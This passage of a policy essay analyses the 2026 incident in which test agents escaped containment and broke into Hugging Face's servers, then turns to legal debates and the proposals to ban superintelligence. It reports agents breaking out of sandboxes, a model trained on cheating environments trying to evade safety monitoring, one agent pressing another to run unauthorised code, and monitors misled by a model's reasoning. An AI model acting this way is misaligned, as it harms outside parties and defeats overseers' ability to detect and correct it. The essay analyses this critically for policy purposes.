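American legislators have fewer powers of this kind but have asked sharper questions. Rep. Casar's office published a follow-up letter asking Anthropic again whether anyone there or at the testing firm had noticed unusual activity before 23 July. The legislators had asked this on 10 August, but Anthropic's reply did not address it.

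### The exemption for research

The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act doesn't cover what happened. The Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market or into service. But the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and the Act doesn't make clear whether it still applies when a laboratory test reaches the real world by accident.

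One reading is that the exemption applies whatever the agents did, because the developer intended a sealed test. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the AI Act is product legislation, designed around the moment a product goes on the market. On that view, the Act is hard to apply to a model that never went on sale, even if the model has broken into someone's servers.

The Commission favours a broader reading. It told Soares that developers' obligations apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement, and told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market. It intends to decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the law, said this was not enough for legal certainty, and that the Act would need updating if the exemption covered such escapes. Risto Uuk of the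 Future of Life Institute argues that the law cannot contain a "regulatory black hole" for experimental agents that escape.

OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the pre-release model that led the attack. If Sol was already on the market, the exemption would be harder to apply to its part in the incident.

The broader reading fits the purpose of the law better, since a break-in does the same harm to its victims whether or not the model responsible has been released. But companies need safety tests to find out what a model can do before customers get it, and they might test less if they risked a fine whenever a test went wrong. The Commission could reduce this risk by penalising careless containment and late reporting, but not the decision to run a dangerous test.

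### Cheating in training and imitation

Both companies suspect that their agents behaved this way partly because of reward hacking during training. Developers train agents by rewarding success on huge numbers of practice tasks, some so badly made that an agent can succeed by cheating, or only by cheating. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack, and that the training then reinforced it.

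Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model in 80 practice environments where earlier models had cheated or could have. They then put it in simulated scenarios, some of them based on the summer's incidents, with another AI model simulating the computers it used. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox, attacked simulated outside systems, and repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring so that it could cheat. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models went as far.

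The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that learning to cheat can make a model more dangerous in other ways, but it doesn't prove that cheating caused the real incidents. The researchers picked the 80 environments for their faults, whereas in the spring Anthropic had flagged only a little over a tenth of its normal training environments for problems of any kind. When the company later looked for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, it found no single cause.

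A model that works against its monitors is directly relevant to step 4, because people who can't trust their monitoring may not know that anything needs correcting. Developers can also weaken monitoring by accident. They catch much misconduct by reading the notes a model writes while reasoning, before it acts. Anthropic admits that it mistakenly trained models on these notes in a fraction of its training runs. It tries to avoid doing so because it fears this could teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

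At OpenAI, misconduct also spread from one agent to another. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that its task didn't call for this. Another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent ran the code. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals passed on by other agents.

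Rare misconduct matters more when agents imitate each other. If one agent in 1,000 would break the rules unprompted, a group of 1,000 has about a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one such agent, and the others may then copy it. A company that tested agents one at a time would rarely see any misconduct.

One incident can't show how often agents would follow each other in this way, and some of OpenAI's agents refused. OpenAI now intends to train models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and those models might behave differently.

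### Did humans correct it afterwards?

OpenAI stopped the tests, restricted access to the model and paused some training. In late August it was still delaying its largest planned training run. Anthropic halted its security tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble, and paused its riskier training for several weeks. These measures worked, which counts against the claim that people have already lost the ability to correct AI systems.

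They worked partly because the agents depended on computers that the companies controlled. Anthropic also found no sign that Claude had tried to copy itself to outside computers, hide what it had done or work with other agents. A superintelligence that could defeat people's attempts to restrain it would presumably do some of these things, but all the systems involved were well below that level, so the incidents can't confirm or refute step 4. They can show how well companies notice and repair failures when the agents are not trying very hard to stop them from doing so.

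The companies' record of detecting and containing escapes is poor. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident, and it began looking only because OpenAI had disclosed a different one. OpenAI took about eight weeks after its first warning to understand what was happening, and its first repair didn't keep the agents offline. There could be other escapes that nobody has found.

Monitoring has improved since then. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents, but its monitors that review records afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning convinced them that nothing was real. Companies that use AI to monitor AI therefore risk having monitors that are misled by the reasoning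 of the models they check.

The case for reassurance is that the agents pursued the tasks they had been given, the causes were fairly ordinary, and the safeguards on released products would have blocked most of the behaviour. OpenAI found that its models were over a hundred times less likely to compromise systems when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT users get. In July Anthropic expressed "cautious optimism" that better controls could overcome this type of risk. The Commission maintains that it already has everything it needs to enforce safeguards.

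Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Soares that the incidents had shown current safeguards to be "entirely inadequate". OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". Paul Christiano, one of its board members, warned in September that the company was not on track to reduce the risk of a "catastrophic" loss of control to an acceptable level (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026)). People who hold this view take little comfort from the agents' harmless goals, because the agents still ignored the limits people had set when they were only trying to pass a test.

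The people worried by these incidents have the stronger argument about the companies' safeguards as of July, though others are right that all the damage could be repaired. Public institutions did little to help repair it. The agents took about four days after regaining internet access to take control of Hugging Face's servers, while the Commission took four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure to prepare a formal investigation. That delay is tolerable as long as the companies can stop their own agents and choose to do so.

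## The call to prohibit superintelligence, and its critics

Campaigners for a prohibition want governments to step in before a company builds a system it can't stop. Their best-known text is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025. The one-sentence statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only after there is broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which is close to Bostrom's definition.

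Five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, religious leaders, and public figures from left and right signed the call, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to President Obama. Counts of the signatures vary, probably because they come from different dates. The newsletter gave a total of over 50,000, and an undated count by the institute is 71,390, including 5,000 people who signed the same petition through the campaign group Ekō. In January 2026 a member of the House of Lords spoke of 800 prominent figures and more than 100,000 others, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

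Later campaigns have asked for different things. In March 2026 a coalition of conservative, progressive and civil-society groups agreed on general principles for AI (Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*). Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a pledge led by online video makers with more than 300 million subscribers, calls for a global slowdown through international agreements.

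### Why a ban instead of ordinary regulation

The preamble lists worries about economic obsolescence, disempowerment, lost freedom and dignity, national security, and possible extinction. Most of these are political, so someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched could still sign for fear of being ruled by machines or their owners.

The case for a ban depends mainly on step 4 of the argument, the claim that humans could not correct a dangerous system once it was built. Governments usually regulate by trial and error. No government required seat belts until companies had sold cars for decades and many people had died. If a superintelligence could stop anyone from changing the rules, people would need to know it was safe before building it.

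Alex Sobel, a British Labour MP, makes the same case in terms of sovereignty. He told Parliament that a superintelligence in Britain would amount to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". A former defence secretary who once thought nuclear war was the greatest danger to humanity now considers superintelligence a threat on the same scale, and argues in a commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank, that Britain's sovereignty over AI depends on prohibiting superintelligence.

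The statement's two conditions address different fears. Requiring a scientific consensus on safety addresses the fear of machines that are hostile or indifferent to people. But a machine that everyone agreed was safe could still keep people as pets, and requiring public buy-in gives the public a say in whether to accept that. The statement doesn't provide a way for the public to change its mind later, though Mill's objection to selling oneself into slavery would require one.

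The statement also leaves open who would decide whether scientists agreed or how much public support was enough. Scientists would have to agree that a superintelligence was safe before anyone had built one. Engineers can do this with bridges because they have a reliable theory of how bridges behave and can test small ones. AI researchers can test weaker systems, but they have no comparable theory of how behavior changes as systems become more capable. A ban on these terms might therefore last for decades. Its supporters would accept that, but people with incurable illnesses who hoped superintelligence would help them might not.

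### The House of Lords and the bills of September 2026

On 29 January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked the British government what plans it had for an international moratorium on superintelligence. He thanked ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban, for its support. In the debate, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, he pointed out that countries had agreed on nuclear disarmament during the Cold War and that over 98 per cent of them had ratified the convention against chemical weapons. He also borrowed Baroness Harding's example of Mary Warnock's committee on embryo research, which proposed a limit of 14 days when scientists could keep an embryo alive for only two days.

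Warnock's rule shows that people can set a limit before anyone is able to exceed it. But its limit is a number of days, which inspectors can count, and nobody has a comparable measure of intelligence. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a less encouraging precedent than Hunt suggested, because the great powers were giving up weapons of limited military use, while both AI superpowers expect AI to make them richer and stronger.

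Other peers were divided. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, called a moratorium and binding international rules "our only hope", however hard they might be to enforce. The Bishop of Hereford wanted a moratorium until machines could combine intelligence with wisdom and love, and people could shut them down safely. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term with Trump in the White House. Lord Tarassenko thought it would be unenforceable and preferred a commission on the ethics of superintelligence. He also asked the government to consider forcing companies to open their models to its AI Security Institute, which still needed the companies' consent. The minister answered that Britain would best protect itself by becoming a world leader in developing and using AI (Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium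 call with strategic safety push*).

Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September. ControlAI had drafted it with help from a parliamentary lawyer (ControlAI, *UK ASI Draft Bill*). Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it and to seek a treaty during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The government declined to back the bill, which was due for its second reading on 13 November (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law without government support.

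In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders became the first prominent politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill on 23 September. It has little chance of passing in a Republican Congress, but several employees of AI companies endorsed it. One of them, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity" (Fortune's *It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026)).

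| Proposal | What counts as superintelligence | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | A ban, with two conditions for lifting it |
| Sobel's bill | AI that could seriously damage British security because it can neutralise, displace or get round human authorities | Criminal offences, limits on precursors, a duty to seek a global ban |
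| Sanders and Casar's bill | AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment | A permanent ban, a pause on advanced AI, a new federal agency |

Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* quotes Sobel's definition, which would put the political argument almost directly into law. It classes a system as superintelligent because of what the system could do to the authorities, regardless of how it scores on tests of reasoning. This avoids the dispute over whether intelligence is one thing or many, but someone would have to judge in advance whether a machine could defeat the state.

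The American definition is much broader than Bostrom's. A system that only matched people across a wide range of tasks would be illegal, and so would one that somebody could easily modify to do so. Current models already outperform people at many tasks, so a court might find that companies had broken the law with products now on sale.

By late November the British government was using some of the campaigners' language. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, was due to lead the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber on 19 November, and planned to ask for binding rules on the most powerful systems (Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). In September a minister had still been describing a policy of regulating most AI where people use it, through existing regulators, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 30 November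 Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
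- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first guardrail resembles the statement's requirement of safety and control. Under a prohibition, a developer that could not meet that requirement would have to stop. Burnham has not said what would happen to such a developer under his compact.

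### What enforcement would require

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, proposes a cabinet-level agency to monitor advanced systems from development to retirement. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown or launching unauthorised cyberattacks, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, similar to the existing penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

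The agency would have to find dangerous systems before they were finished. It could test weaker models and forbid further training when they came too close to the limit, but models often recognise tests and behave differently in them. The agency would also need to inspect models that companies use only internally, like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

Inspectors can look for large data centres for now, but this will get harder. If the efficiency of algorithms kept tripling every year, a system that takes 81,000 chips to build today would take 1,000 in four years, and many more organisations could afford it. To maintain the same effect, governments would have to lower the limit on computing power every year or restrict research on algorithms, which people can do at home and publish freely. Tarassenko's objection is therefore stronger against a permanent ban than against a pause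 of a few years. A ban would also be easiest to enforce if it began soon.

The Future of Life Institute now also wants to restrict how developers build AI. In September several heads of state jointly called for control of the most advanced models. Mark Brakel, the institute's director of policy, responded that companies should immediately limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI (Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*). Enforcing such a rule would not require a definition of superintelligence. But AI already does much of the research at the leading companies, so the rule would have to distinguish ordinary programming help from a machine that designs its successor.

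A national ban might only move the work abroad, so both bills would commit their governments to seeking international agreements. When world leaders called at the United Nations for AI to develop at a safer pace, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, welcomed this but said the urgency required practical solutions (Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). A treaty would also have to bind the governments that enforced it. If defence ministries could continue the work in secret, the ban would remove their commercial competitors and make it easier for one state to gain sole control of the technology.

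### What AI researchers expect

In late 2023, Katja Grace led a survey of researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. The 2,778 who replied were about 15 per cent of those contacted. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

The wording of the question strongly affected the answers. One group estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 5 per cent. Another group estimated the probability that AI would cause such an outcome because humans could not control it, and the median was 10 per cent. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because the first question covers every way AI could cause the outcome, including loss of control. Both questions also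 combine extinction with disempowerment, so the answers don't show how many researchers expected people to survive but lose power.

The forecast dates depended even more on the wording of the question. The researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for automating every occupation the equivalent date was 2116. Politicians who quote these surveys seldom mention such differences. Strasburger told the Lords that a majority of researchers in the 2022 survey had given at least a 10 per cent chance of something as bad as extinction. That is about right for the question on control, but 48 per cent gave at least that chance when asked about extremely bad outcomes in general.

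The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, repeatedly questions the same group of more than 300 specialists. It can therefore show whether people change their minds, whereas a difference between two separate surveys may only reflect who replied. In an early round, the average expert gave about a 23 per cent chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI compresses years of research into days or weeks. OpenAI's agents did that for one famous problem in September 2026, so the panel may have been too cautious, at least about mathematics.

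These surveys are better evidence that informed people take the danger seriously than of how large it is. Researchers who publish at AI conferences know more than most people about what AI systems can do. But disempowerment also depends on how armies, courts and voters respond, and these researchers are not necessarily experts on that.

### What the public wants

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In February 2026, 63 per cent chose "too quickly", 19 per cent "about the right pace" and 2 per cent "too slowly" in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), while 16 per cent weren't sure. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent said "too fast". A few weeks later, 71 per cent of Democrats, 66 per cent of Republicans and 59 per cent of independents gave that answer to a similar question. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing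 too fast* reached the same general conclusion in October.

Other questions produce different majorities. When Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, 8 in 10 chose careful development. This is more than Pew's figure, even though the question mentioned a rival, probably because hardly anyone objects to being careful. AI companies also describe themselves as careful, so many of those voters may want nothing that the companies would oppose. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a slight majority think AI has developed faster than they expected, but people surprised by the pace may still welcome it.

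The poll closest to the statement is the Future of Life Institute's own, from 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 64 per cent agreed, while 5 per cent supported the status quo. The 64 per cent includes both people who never want superhuman AI and people who would accept it once it was proven safe and controllable. These two groups would disagree if scientists ever reached a consensus that it was. The status quo option described fast, unregulated development, which few people would choose.

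None of these questions mentioned what people would give up under a ban. Support might fall if the question mentioned slower medical research, or rise if it mentioned the break-ins of July. Enforcing a ban would also require trust in whoever oversees it, and Fox News found voters divided over who should oversee AI. Twenty-eight per cent chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president.

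### Do frightening comparisons distract people?

Critics often say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. In every group, people worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

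This is good evidence against the claim that ordinary readers can worry about only one thing at a time. It is weaker evidence about governments, which have limited staff and parliamentary time. A minister who sets up an institute to test for loss of control may lack the staff to inspect the software that manages warehouse workers.

Comparisons might also influence policy by suggesting what kind of problem AI is. In a 2023 review, *AI is Like…*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI and sorted them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how it relates to people, its role in society, or its effects. If AI is seen as a product, the obvious remedy is liability law. If it is seen as a weapon, the remedy is arms control, and if it is seen as a second species, people may think about borders and war. Maas warns policymakers against relying on any single analogy.

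Experiments on other subjects give mixed evidence on whether metaphors can change people's minds. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky reported that people who read about crime as a "beast" preferred more policing than people who read about it as a "virus". In 2014 Gerard Steen and colleagues ran four follow-up experiments that included a version of the text without any metaphor, and found that the metaphor had no effect. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement whichever version they read. If the same is true of superintelligence, it would matter little whether a campaigner compared people to ants or to gorillas.

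### The charge that the argument serves its builders

James O'Sullivan, who studies technology and culture at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that talk of superintelligence is itself a way of gaining power. He says the people who warn most loudly are building the systems they warn about. In his view, their warnings make them seem like humanity's reluctant guardians and help justify huge investment, little regulation and leaving decisions to a few people. He adds that they describe superintelligence as inevitable, and that once the public accepts this, it stops asking whether anyone should build it and considers only who should build it first.

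O'Sullivan argues that governments, meanwhile, neglect people AI already harms. Handheld devices direct and time Amazon's warehouse workers. Content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, watch videos of abuse so that AI can learn to filter them. His main evidence about governments is that their strictest or most ambitious measures concern the most capable models. For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned labour and civil rights, but its strictest requirements applied to models trained with very large amounts of computing power.

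He also cites the failed dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023. OpenAI's board, whose job was to restrain the company on humanity's behalf, removed Altman because it doubted his candour. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within days. O'Sullivan concludes that companies set their rhetoric aside when it conflicts with making money. The episode does show that a board can't restrain a chief executive whom both the investors and the staff support, which is a problem for anyone who relies on the companies to govern themselves.

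But an argument can serve someone's interests and still be true. Tobacco companies would have gained if smoking had been safe, but researchers had to examine lungs to find out whether it was. Many people who make the argument about superintelligence have nothing to sell. Butler and Turing made versions of it before there was an AI industry, and Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped create modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers.

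O'Sullivan's claim that forecasts of human-level AI keep being pushed back was fair for most of the field's history, but it is much weaker after a year in which AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. His description of the theory as disconnected from real AI systems has also become much less convincing since the attack on Hugging Face.

The call for a prohibition fits O'Sullivan's account least well. It treats superintelligence as something people can refuse to build, and if it succeeded, the companies would lose the product that supposedly justifies their valuations. O'Sullivan suggests that developers might have to demonstrate safety before deployment, that citizens' assemblies might decide on contentious uses of AI, and that treaties might limit the most dangerous research. These proposals are close to what the signatories want, though he would also apply such rules to today's systems.

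His criticism works better against people who accept the danger and conclude that their own company or country must build superintelligence first. The same belief in an overwhelmingly powerful machine can be used to justify both banning it and racing to build it. This helps explain why some critics distrusted the companies when their leaders began to ask for a slowdown.

### A slowdown and an antitrust suit

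In July 2026 senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together and put more effort into safety. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

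Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in California on behalf of subscribers across the country. They claim that the leaders made an illegal agreement and that slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object if a company slows down on its own, or if companies ask Congress or the White House for regulation (Fortune, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*).

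American law makes it hard for competitors to defend an agreement among themselves by saying that it protects the public. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the Supreme Court that it had forbidden its members to compete on price because cheap engineering might be dangerous. The Court rejected that defence and left it to Congress to decide whether competition was bad for safety. The subscribers still have to prove that there was an agreement, and four executives publicly supporting the same idea on the same day does not necessarily amount to one.

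The subscribers' lawyer, Nick Rowley, also appeals to the danger of superintelligence, saying that AI could "kill us all" if profit-seeking companies control safety through private agreements. His argument is close to O'Sullivan's objection. If four companies set the pace of AI among themselves, they gain authority over a question that concerns everyone, even if the pace they choose is sensible.

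The alternative is for each company to decide alone, which is how the race began. A company that slows down by itself loses customers and staff to its competitors, and the most dangerous system may still arrive at about the same time. Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that the companies could talk, while Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who replied opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might protect companies that share safety research, but it would do less to protect an agreement to delay products, which is the kind antitrust law exists to prevent.

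### The White House in autumn 2026

The companies were asking for help from President Trump, who on 14 September had called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). On 4 October he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

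In September Trump denied that there was a serious risk, but by November he accepted that there was something to manage. He opposed strong regulation throughout, and his condition about China would rule out any pause that China did not join. If China's leaders take the same position, each government can support guardrails in principle while waiting for the other to act first.

His choice of the director of national intelligence suggests he sees superintelligence largely as a security matter. An intelligence chief is well placed to find out what China is building and to stop spies from stealing American models. But intelligence agencies work in secret, and the public could hardly give or refuse its "buy-in" to a project it didn't know about.
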